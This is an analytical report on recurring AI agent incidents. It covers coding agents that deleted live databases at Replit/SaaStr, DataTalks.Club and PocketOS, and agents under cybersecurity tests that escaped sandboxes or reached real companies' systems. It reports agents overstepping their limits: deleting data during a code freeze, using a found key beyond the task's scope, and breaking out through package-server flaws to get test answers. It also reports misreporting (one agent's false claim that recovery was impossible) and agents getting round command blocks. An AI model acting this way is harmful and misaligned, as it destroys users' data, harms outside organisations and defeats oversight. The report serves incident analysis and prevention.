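# Why the same AI agent incidents keep happening in different organisations

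## What counts as the same incident happening again

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that can use tools to run commands, edit files, call online services or send payments, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. A coding agent is an AI agent that writes and runs software, often with access to a company's servers. Since 2025, agents in one organisation after another have deleted live databases and entered outside companies' systems during tests, even though the earlier cases were public. Explaining why these failures repeat first requires deciding what makes two of them the same.

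In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online programming platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the running system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then produced a false message that recovery was impossible. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases.

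Nine months later, on 24 April 2026, a coding agent hit a credential mismatch at PocketOS, a small firm whose software runs car-rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a test copy of the system. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered the data, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

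The two deletions differ in product, task and route to the data. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) groups them with a third, at the online community DataTalks.Club. The paper points out that in all three cases the agent's instructions did not stop it, and the data survived only in a layer that the agent could not reach.

### Incidents and near misses

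Several later papers start from a definition published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, so deleting a business database qualifies. The paper classes near misses, events that could have led to an incident, separately as "AI hazards".

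Other sources define an incident differently, and the definition greatly affects the totals. The AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on press reports, includes "near harm" as well as harm (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) counts an event if an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal, so it includes attacks that security researchers demonstrate on commercial products. Of the 199 incidents in its pool, 72 did harm in ordinary use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records, of which 184 involve a real party with a real loss.

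The narrow sense of "incident" is more useful for studying repeats. An incident is an event in which an agent's action harmed a real person or organisation, and a near miss is an event in which it could have but did not.

### When two incidents share a pattern

A recurrence is a new incident with the same causal pattern as an earlier, publicly known one. The difficulty is mostly in deciding whether two causal patterns are the same.

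The AI Incident Database has a strict definition of a repeat. McGregor and colleagues define a "variant" as an incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as a known one. They wanted to spare editors from opening a new file each time, since a face-recognition system at a checkpoint, for example, may misidentify people every day. But under this rule a repeat in another company's product can never be a variant, however closely it resembles the first incident. The database lists the Replit deletion as Incident 1152 (on its *SaaStr* page) and the PocketOS deletion as a separate case, Incident 1469 (on its *Railway API* page).

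Wang and colleagues sort more loosely, grouping their 199 incidents into 38 classes by the setting in which the agent worked and the root cause closest to its decision. One class, coding agents that acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong database or file path, contains 21 incidents. These labels are judgements. When the researchers had a model relabel the 72 real-harm incidents without seeing the first labels, it chose the same root cause for 55. In rebuilt versions of the incidents, root cause explained 18% of the variation in how often agents did harm, and the particulars of each case explained 75%. The classes are therefore coarse, and two incidents in the same class may need quite different repairs.

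A more practical test is whether a single measure would have prevented both incidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) takes a similar approach. It divides causes into system factors (training, standing instructions), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors (such as misreading a request), and advises analysts to put a borderline cause wherever it best helps the search for a remedy. By this test, the Replit and PocketOS incidents share a contextual factor, because each agent had the power to delete live data, which its development work did not require. Withholding that power would have prevented both. Replit's own remedy would not have prevented the PocketOS incident, because that agent was already working in a separate staging environment and used a key to reach outside it.

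Where a repeat happens also matters, because it determines who could have prevented it. Some repeats happen inside one organisation, which has all the information it needs but may still fail to share it internally. *Rates of Serious Surgical Errors in California and Plans to Prevent Recurrence* (Cohen, Lui and colleagues, 2021) identified 16 hospitals where surgeons had left an object in a patient more than once; in 12 of them, the repeats came from different departments. Other repeats happen to different customers of the same product. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including a December 2025 case in which the agent deleted files after the user had told it not to run anything. In these cases, the manufacturer can see the complaints and change the product for every customer.

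When an incident happens again in a different product, as with PocketOS after Replit, no single vendor is responsible for both products, and fixing one doesn't fix the other. To prevent these repeats, companies have to share information, or many of them have to adopt a safer design.

### Why a count is not a rate

Wang and colleagues count 63 incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026. This looks like a technology becoming more dangerous, and it may be one, but the figures cannot settle the matter. A published count is the product of three quantities:

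reported incidents = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that become public

Suppose agents run a million sessions in one year and cause harm in one of every 100,000, which makes 10 incidents. The next year they run ten million sessions and cause harm in one of every 400,000, which makes 25. The number of incidents has risen two and a half times, even though each session is a quarter as likely to cause harm.

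Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires a denominator, the amount of use in which they occurred, and no figure for agent use matches what the catalogues cover. If the 2026 pace held to December, the year's total would be about 163, or 2.6 times the 2025 figure. The risk per task would still have fallen if agents had done more than 2.6 times as much work and the same share of incidents had become public. That share is as uncertain as the amount of use. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that its news-based monitor probably holds only a subset of events, and Kumar and colleagues warn that their own counts reflect who publishes.

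Surgical error rates can be calculated because the number of operations is known. Moppett and Moppett (2015), in *Surgical caseload and the risk of surgical Never Events in England*, divided three years of errors by the number of operations and found a rate of one in 16,423. Yet Olivarius-McAllister, Pandit and colleagues (2020), in *How can never event data be used*, note that UK regulators still use absolute numbers when they judge hospitals, without regard to workload. Across 151 hospital trusts, those numbers correlated with workload (r² = 0.51), so roughly half of the variation between trusts was associated with how busy they were.

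A claim that agents, or a particular safeguard, are getting better or worse requires a rate. Some other questions can be answered without one. The people who lost their data care about the total, and a single repeat shows that public knowledge of the first case did not prevent the second.

### Never events and the hierarchy of controls

The errors in those hospital figures are "never events", serious medical incidents that the health service lists as wholly preventable, such as surgery on the wrong side of the body. England's list dates from 2009. According to the definition quoted in an NHS England consultation that closed in May 2024, an incident belongs on the list if national guidance already provides "strong systemic protective barriers" that every hospital should have in place. Never events are useful for comparison because the failures are known and named in advance, and some of them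 keep happening.

To find out why, NHS England ranked the safety measure for each type of event on the hierarchy of controls, a workplace safety scale that runs from removing a hazard at the top to telling people to be careful at the bottom. NHS England was concerned with medicine, and the agent examples in the table apply the same logic to software.

| Level, strongest first | What it does | Medical example | Agent example |
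| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elimination | Removes the hazard | Discarding the air flowmeters to which staff could connect a patient who needs oxygen | Deleting every key to the live database from the places an agent can read |
| Substitution | Replaces the hazard with a less harmful one | Stocking a lower strength of the sedative midazolam | Running the agent's tests on a temporary database in place of the live one |
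| Engineering controls | Change equipment or surroundings so that harm is harder to do | A connector that fits only the correct device | A scoped credential, meaning an access key that works only for named systems and actions |
| Administrative and behavioural controls | Change how people work, through rules, checklists, training or review | A checklist, or review by a senior colleague | A code freeze, or a rule that an engineer reads the agent's plan before it runs |
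| General behavioural advice | Urges people to take care | A hand-hygiene campaign | A post that urges customers to check what their keys allow |

An instruction to the agent, such as "never run destructive commands", fits best on the fourth level because it works only if the agent follows it, much as a surgical checklist works only if the team follows it.

NHS England accepts only the top three levels as strong barriers. Preventing wrong-site surgery, wrong implants and objects left inside patients depends mainly on the fourth, so by the official definition these incidents are not wholly preventable and should not be on the list. That conclusion assumes the ranking is right about which measures work, which is an empirical question.

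### Forcing functions and default configurations

A forcing function is a design feature that blocks an action until a safety condition is met. For example, Railway's dashboard does not delete a project until the user confirms. How well this protects the project depends on who can meet the condition. An agent may be able to click through a confirmation as easily as a person, so Crane asks for one that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message.

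A default configuration is the set of settings a product has when the user changes nothing. At the time of the PocketOS deletion, a volume deleted through Railway's dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but deletion through its API was immediate. Railway then applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions. The API still accepts the request without any check, so the delay is not a forcing function, but it protects even customers who have never heard of PocketOS.

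The key that the agent found is also an example of a default, though the two sides describe it differently. Crane writes that every Railway key carried full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the easiest route led to one with more access than the work required. On either account, a user could easily end up with a key that gave far too much access. Database software has similar defaults. In most of the systems that Kaya and colleagues tested, the vendor's quickstart instructions give the agent an administrator's account with no effective limits.

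### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case report is an account of one incident from the victim, the vendor or a journalist. It can establish that something happened, and therefore that it is possible, and it usually suggests a cause, but it may be wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports against the most detailed source they could find, corrected 76 and found two that their sources contradicted. One of the two blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and found human error. A root cause analysis is a structured investigation that ends in recommended changes. It goes into more depth than a case report, but it needs activity logs and other records that companies rarely publish.

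Charles Perrow's 1984 "normal accident" theory, which NHS England cites, gives one reason to expect failures to repeat. It holds that complex, tightly linked systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. Investigators can use such a theory to decide what to look for and to work out what should be true if it is right, but the theory alone cannot show that any particular accident happened that way.

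A registry study looks for patterns in a registry, which is a shared catalogue of incidents from many organisations. It can show which kinds of failure become public and which of those recur, but it cannot give failure rates. It is also poor evidence of how well safeguards work, because safeguards that work rarely make the news. The sources for 390 of the 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry contain no information on how controls performed.

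Long-run counts follow one type of event over years, ideally with a denominator. They can show whether a problem shrank after a known change, but only if the definition and reporting habits stayed the same, which they often did not. The English list dropped the extraction of a wrong tooth in 2018, so any total that spans that year mixes two definitions.

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question using a search method fixed in advance. This guards against picking only the convenient studies, but it doesn't make up for weaknesses in the studies themselves.

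Trials come closest to proving cause. Researchers apply a measure to one group and withhold it from another, preferably at random, so that a difference in outcome comes from the measure and not from the sort of people who chose it. Wang and colleagues applied the same logic to agents by rebuilding 96 incidents offline, each with a matched control that lacked only the blamed hazard, and running five current models on both. The models did harm in 18% to 33% of the sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of those without it. This is good evidence that the hazards cause the harm, but a simulation can't show how often agents at real companies encounter them.

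The last kind is a population-wide change, where a regulator or manufacturer alters something for everyone at once and researchers compare the figures before and after. The setting is real and the numbers can be large, but there is no control group, and other things may have changed in the same years. After a national alert told English hospitals to get rid of air flowmeters, mistaken connections fell from 50 in 2018/19 to 8 in 2022/23. NHS England reports that never events with weaker controls stayed roughly level, so a general improvement in hospital safety is a less likely explanation for the fall.

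## Case reports: coding agents that deleted live data

Most of what is known about agents deleting live data comes from a few people who lost data and wrote about it. The accounts from SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS are detailed enough to follow step by step. An outage at Amazon is harder to reconstruct because the company and its anonymous employees describe it differently. A fifth story, about a Swedish television series, probably involved no agent.

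### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Lemkin had spent nine days building his application by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent in plain language, a practice called vibe coding. According to SaaStr, the trouble began when the agent's database queries came back empty. The agent then ran destructive commands that erased at least 1,196 company profiles and the executives' records. Lemkin had repeatedly told it to change nothing, eleven times in capital letters.

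At the time, Replit's applications used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. An agent doing development work could therefore write to the live records. Replit also offered no way to lock a project, so the code freeze existed only as a request in the conversation with the agent.

The agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune reported that Lemkin nevertheless recovered the data manually. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a lie, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The false answer could equally have been due to ignorance. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into what had gone wrong.

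### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering. On 26 February 2026 he was moving a second project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. He published a timeline in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, under the name alexeyondata.

The accident turns on a program called Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file", a list of everything it has built, and its destroy command deletes everything on that list. The deletion took five steps:

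1. Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as his live course platform, to save perhaps $5–10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore found no record of any infrastructure and began to build all of it again. He stopped it partway.
3. He asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
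4. Meanwhile he copied an archive from the old computer, which contained the original state file. The agent unpacked it over the current one, and Grigorev did not notice.
5. The agent reported that it could not finish the clean-up piece by piece and proposed the destroy command as simpler. Grigorev let it run. Terraform's list now described the live platform, so Terraform deleted the live platform.

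AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and the support staff found a copy that he could not see from his own account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev added that he had been running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks, and that he had explicitly told it not to touch the live production system and to show him a list before deleting anything. His original post mentions only that he wanted to leave the existing infrastructure alone. In both versions, he saw the destroy command and allowed it. Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but the deletion also required the swapped state file and Grigorev's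 consent.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The key that Cursor's agent found at PocketOS was one Crane had created to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could delete anything. The agent used the key to send one deletion request to Railway's API, which lets programs give Railway commands, and Railway carried it out at once.

Crane lists two instructions that should have stopped the agent. His project rules prohibited guessing, and Cursor's standing instructions prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent broke the spirit of Cursor's rule, but the rule could be read strictly as not covering the deletion.

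With the volume's backups gone as well, Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping car-rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he still did not know whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway later recovered it. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, and according to TechRadar's *It took 9 seconds*, Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in.

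Railway had already seen this failure. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer was trying to repair a database with two volumes attached in the same place. The customer sent the same kind of deletion request, mistakenly removed the volume with the live data, and then asked for help on Railway's support forum in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the 48-hour recovery period did not cover deletions made through the API. The post does not mention an AI agent. Railway closed this gap only after the PocketOS case, which *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) gives as the reason for the change.

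### Amazon and the Swedish television series

In mid-December 2025 AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud, failed in one region of mainland China. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

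In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error", in this case a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and added that no customer had asked about it. Amazon did not say what Kiro did. The claim that Kiro chose the deletion rests on anonymous sources, and Amazon has not disputed it. The reports describe an outage, not a loss of data.

The other Amazon stories do not belong with the deletions. Amazon denied that a second outage in the Financial Times article had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. In March 2026 the newspaper reported on outages of Amazon's shopping site. According to Fortune (2026), an internal document prepared for a meeting first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but the phrase was removed before the meeting. Amazon responded that only one of the recent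 outages involved an AI tool, which had drawn wrong advice from an outdated internal wiki. An engineer, rather than the tool, took the harmful step by following that advice.

The television story has weaker support. On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that an agent had wiped the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, from the production company's server. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the claim in English. According to *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026), the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reported TV4's denial. TV4 is a named source, though not a neutral one, and nobody has put forward evidence that an agent was responsible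 beyond the anonymous sources' claim. Whatever the cause, the finished season was lost and needed a complete new edit, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027.

### Which barriers were missing

The table covers the four incidents that involved an agent. A barrier counts as missing if it did not exist or nobody had switched it on.

| Case | Separate test and live systems | Scoped credentials | Block on destructive commands | Backups stored elsewhere |
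| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replit and SaaStr | Missing: one database for both | Missing: the agent could write to live records | Missing: the freeze was only an instruction | Partly present: earlier versions survived |
| DataTalks.Club | Missing: one Terraform setup for the old and new projects | Missing: the agent's access covered the live platform | Missing: permission checks and deletion protection were off | Missing on Grigorev's side; AWS held a hidden copy |
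| PocketOS | Present, but the agent found a key that reached outside staging | Missing: a key meant for web domains could delete volumes | Missing in the API, which had no confirmation or delay | Missing in the volume; Railway held off-site copies |
| Amazon and Kiro | Not public | Missing: Amazon says the role was misconfigured | Missing, if the anonymous sources are right that nobody intervened | Not public |

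In every case the agent had more access than its task required. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev had asked the agent to remove duplicates, so it needed permission to delete things, but it did not need access to the course platform. If its key had been limited to the new project, the destroy command would have failed even with the wrong state file loaded. Such a key would have been awkward to set up, however, because Grigorev ran both projects on shared infrastructure to save a few dollars a month.

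The agents also used deletion to get past minor obstacles. PocketOS's agent hit a credential mismatch, and Grigorev's could not clear duplicates. Kiro was fixing a fault, according to the anonymous account. In the Replit case, the link between the empty queries and the deletion is less certain, because it depends largely on the agent's own explanation.

None of the cases had a block on destructive commands either. Such a block is more useful in the database or the host, where it applies however the request arrives, than in the agent's command line, where it stops only the commands its designer thought of. Grigorev told Rootly about a post he had seen in which a user had blocked the command for deleting files and the agent wrote a short Python program that did the same thing. Prisma, which makes database software, describes an even easier way round. When one of its warnings stops an automated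 run, the error message includes the option that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to finish the job adds it. Prisma also cites a case in which a request to add one field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed to the live database.

At both DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a single request deleted the data and the backups the owner was counting on. Neither owner had a recent backup that could survive the deletion of the original. Both recovered their data from a copy held by their host, which they hadn't known existed.

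Other similarities between the cases matter less. Claude models were used in both the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deletions, but the DataTalks.Club agent ran a command that its user had seen and allowed, while the PocketOS agent went looking for a key on its own. News reports describe the agents as ignoring orders. That fits Replit well but fits DataTalks.Club poorly, because the user and, as far as anyone can tell, the agent were trying to delete only the duplicates. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but a person who sends the same request loses the data just as fast, as the earlier Railway customer found.

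Entries in the AI Incident Database can be worded alike without describing similar failures. On the *Incident 1152* page, which covers the Replit deletion, an editor linked a case from the same month in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI reportedly deleted a user's files. Software that compares the wording of entries added a case in which a security robot ended up in a fountain.

### What a confession can show

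The agents at Replit and PocketOS both wrote admissions when their users questioned them, and these texts spread widely. A language model writes such an answer after the event, in response to a question and with the text of the session as input. The answer is therefore not a log of the process that led to the command, although readers tend to treat it as a witness statement.

Some of what the agent wrote after the PocketOS deletion is useful because other people can check it. The agent listed the rules it had received, and Crane confirms that they match his project rules and Cursor's published instructions. It also described what it had done, and Railway's records show the deletion request. But nobody can check from the outside its claim that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. The model may have made that guess before running the command, or it may have composed a plausible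 reason afterwards.

The Replit agent's explanation deserves even less trust. It wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware, and rated the damage 95 out of 100 when asked. It had also given Lemkin a false answer about whether he could recover his data, and no other evidence supports its account of its own motives.

A confession also directs attention to the agent's conduct, because that is what the user asked about. The PocketOS confession, as Crane quotes it, lists what the agent failed to do: verify, ask, and read the documentation. It does not mention that a key for web domains could delete volumes, that the API had no delay, or that the backups were in the same place as the data. An investigator who treated it as a root cause analysis would conclude that the agent needed stricter instructions, although its instructions were already strict. A far better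 way to find the cause is to repeat the situation many times and change one condition at a time, as Wang and colleagues did in their simulations.

### Who was at fault

In all four cases somebody blames the person in charge of the agent. At DataTalks.Club that person, Grigorev, agrees and wrote, "This incident was my fault". The facts support him, since he rejected the advice to separate the projects, turned off the permission checks and let the destroy command run. But he told Rootly that he would not have made this mistake by hand. If he had unpacked the production state file himself, he would have known it was there. Because the agent unpacked it, he approved the command without knowing that the file was there and made the command dangerous.

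The case against Lemkin is weaker. The Stack faulted him for believing the agent when Replit's documentation described the rollback feature. Lemkin partly accepted this and told Fortune that he would now challenge such an answer. But knowing the documentation better would only have shortened the scare, not prevented the deletion, which Masad himself said "should never be possible".

The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blames the PocketOS incident on a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane says he never made that decision, and that the agent found the key in a file unrelated to its task. But he had left a powerful key where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of his data outside Railway, which were real lapses, though ordinary ones for a small company.

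Crane directs most of his criticism at Railway. Abdelwahab concedes the main point, that the API lacked a delay. Crane overstated his complaint about keys, because Abdelwahab lists a type that users can restrict to a single project and environment. But such a key might not have helped, because if the domains belonged to the live service, a key restricted to the live environment could presumably have deleted the live volume too. The right key for the job would have been limited to certain actions. The only option in Abdelwahab's list with permissions that fine is a login method for third-party applications.

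Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The Decoder reported that it also called the involvement of AI "a coincidence". The first claim is sound, as the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April shows, but it does not make the AI's involvement a coincidence. The misconfigured role determined what Kiro could delete, but if the sources are right, Kiro chose to delete it, and the outage required both. Amazon sells coding agents to its cloud customers, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the permissions.

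The remaining possible cause is the model. Crane expected vendors to say he should have used a better one, so he pointed out that he had used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship at the time. The DataTalks.Club deletion is also hard to blame simply on an incompetent model, because Claude Code had given good advice earlier that evening. A more careful model would probably make such deletions rarer, but in Wang and colleagues' simulations, removing the hazard made more difference than changing the model.

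### Which deletions become public

The four agent cases became known for reasons largely unrelated to their severity. Lemkin runs a business community and posted about his experiment during it. Crane invited journalists to contact him. Amazon employees told a newspaper about the company's outage. The Railway customer who lost live data on 13 April wrote a few polite paragraphs in a support forum and received one reply. Deletions like that one may be common, with or without an agent, but famous cases cannot show how often they happen.

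The first version of a story also tends to last. Crane published his account before Railway had recovered the data, so *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Counts of permanent losses based on entries like this will be too high.

The table of missing barriers is limited evidence of how much those barriers matter, because safeguards that work rarely make the news. If nine in ten companies gave their agents overly broad keys, about nine in ten deletions would involve such keys even if the keys had no effect on the risk. There is still reason to think that broad keys increase the risk, because a host that checks permissions will refuse a request from a key that lacks the required permission. How much harm this prevents in practice depends on how often agents make such requests,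 which no case report records.

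## Case reports: agents under test that entered real systems

In 2026, four AI companies disclosed that agents under test had entered the systems of real organisations. In some cases, neither the AI company nor the organisation noticed for months, whereas an owner whose live database disappears usually notices within hours.

Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity evaluations, which AI companies use to test how well a new model can break into computers. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, where the agent must retrieve a secret from a made-up company's machine. AI companies turn off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the model's full ability. That leaves the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, as the main protection for everyone outside it.

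### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Their sandbox had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that nobody had instructed the agents to target Hugging Face.

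The technical report that OpenAI published in August traces the trouble back to May:

- **8–13 May:** An agent in training tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails. Other agents start leaving each other notes on the server.
- **26 May:** Agents reach the internet through the server. Around this time an internal team sees both the notes and the forbidden internet access.
- **26–27 June:** Agents in an ExploitGym run take administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the run need not stop.
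- **4–7 July:** The agents' activity brings the server down. OpenAI closes the routes they had used, and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents reach the internet again, through a different flaw in the same program.
- **11–13 July:** Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live infrastructure.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible.
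- **19–21 July:** A new alert leads OpenAI to the connection. It informs Hugging Face on 20 July and the public the next day.

OpenAI went public one day after it made the connection, but about eight weeks after its own staff first saw agents on the internet. It concedes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the notes, or did not understand them, when they dealt with the outage in early July. The July escape was a recurrence within one organisation. The repair was also too narrow, because OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about but kept the server, which had others.

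### Anthropic

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching the records of its own evaluations. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covers 141,006 runs, in which the company found three incidents within a day. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, notified its contractor and the affected organisations on 27 July, and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed anything.

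The contractor was Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers and helps run them. In its prompts, Anthropic told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But Claude did have internet access, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used what it obtained to enter a security firm's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

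Anthropic found a fourth case in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The first search had missed that set of records. Anthropic disclosed the case in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and had found nothing else as serious.

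These searches covered a known number of runs, so they give an incident rate, which the deletion cases do not. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rate applies only to models that were told to attack something and had no cyber safeguards, so it is a poor guide to ordinary use. It also depends on how well the search worked, as the January case shows.

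### Meta, Google and the shared contractor

On 5 August Meta confirmed that its Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold) quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it was still investigating and would publish a full retrospective. The model's instructions are not public. The date of the intrusion is not public either, so outsiders cannot work out how long Meta took to disclose it.

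Google's cases came out last. In September the company confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, again in a test run by Irregular, according to a news report summarised by Willison (2026). OpenAI also had a case involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face case. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists it with Meta's and Anthropic's cases.

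Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the contractor's account. Its engineers invented a company name for a scenario about a malicious employee and did not notice that it matched a real web domain. The instructions gave the agent the target's addresses inside Irregular's own network. In a handful of runs, models went to the real domain instead, often after hundreds of steps. Irregular says this happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. It argues that all the cases disclosed after 30 July came from this one scenario and are "not materially separate incidents".

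Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Anthropic's account also fits badly with a single scenario, because each of its first three incidents used a different scenario and only the first involved the matching name. Irregular wrote that it had waited for all the relevant customers to comment, but Google's three cases became public only afterwards.

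### One failure or several

Closing the connection and checking it before each run would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as the company writes, and presumably the other cases in Irregular's tests too. The cases are best understood as one setup error that reached four AI companies through a shared contractor, so they are weak evidence that the companies made the same mistake independently. The companies did have their own chance to catch the error. Anthropic writes that it or Irregular could have checked the network, used live monitoring and read the logs more closely.

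The Hugging Face case needs a different fix, because checking the sandbox's settings would have shown nothing wrong. The sandbox was closed, and the agents forced their way out.

In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs from its statements. It based the change on experiments in which it restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same outputs without the preceding session were much more likely to interpret them as coming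 from a real system. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and could not find a single root cause for it in the model's training.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead far less often. A clear statement of scope might therefore have been enough to stop Opus 4.7, whereas Mythos 5 needed something stronger. Neither explanation fits OpenAI's agents, which were looking for a way to cheat.

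Internet access in these tests is sometimes intentional. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 access in one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there too, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute told The Record that it had found no harm.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's cases both involved a blocked task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their notes to each other. Time may explain part of that link, because agents that worked longer were also more likely to join in. At Anthropic, both Opus 4.7 and the research model went looking on the internet after they had trouble reaching the fictional target. The PocketOS deletion began in a similar way.

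### Before or after the first disclosure

OpenAI made its disclosure on 21 July 2026, so only an intrusion after that date could show that a company had failed to learn from the public record. The table gives the dates and adds two cases that involved no intrusion, both from *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

| When it happened | What happened | When it became public |
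| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 and January 2026 | OpenAI models uploaded files to public hosting services without asking | 16 September 2026 |
| January 2026 | An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | September 2026 |
| April 2026 onwards | Three Claude models entered the systems of three organisations | 30 July 2026 |
| May 2026 | Gemini entered the systems of three companies | September 2026 |
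| Not public | Muse Spark, and an OpenAI model, attacked outside systems in Irregular's tests | Early August 2026 |
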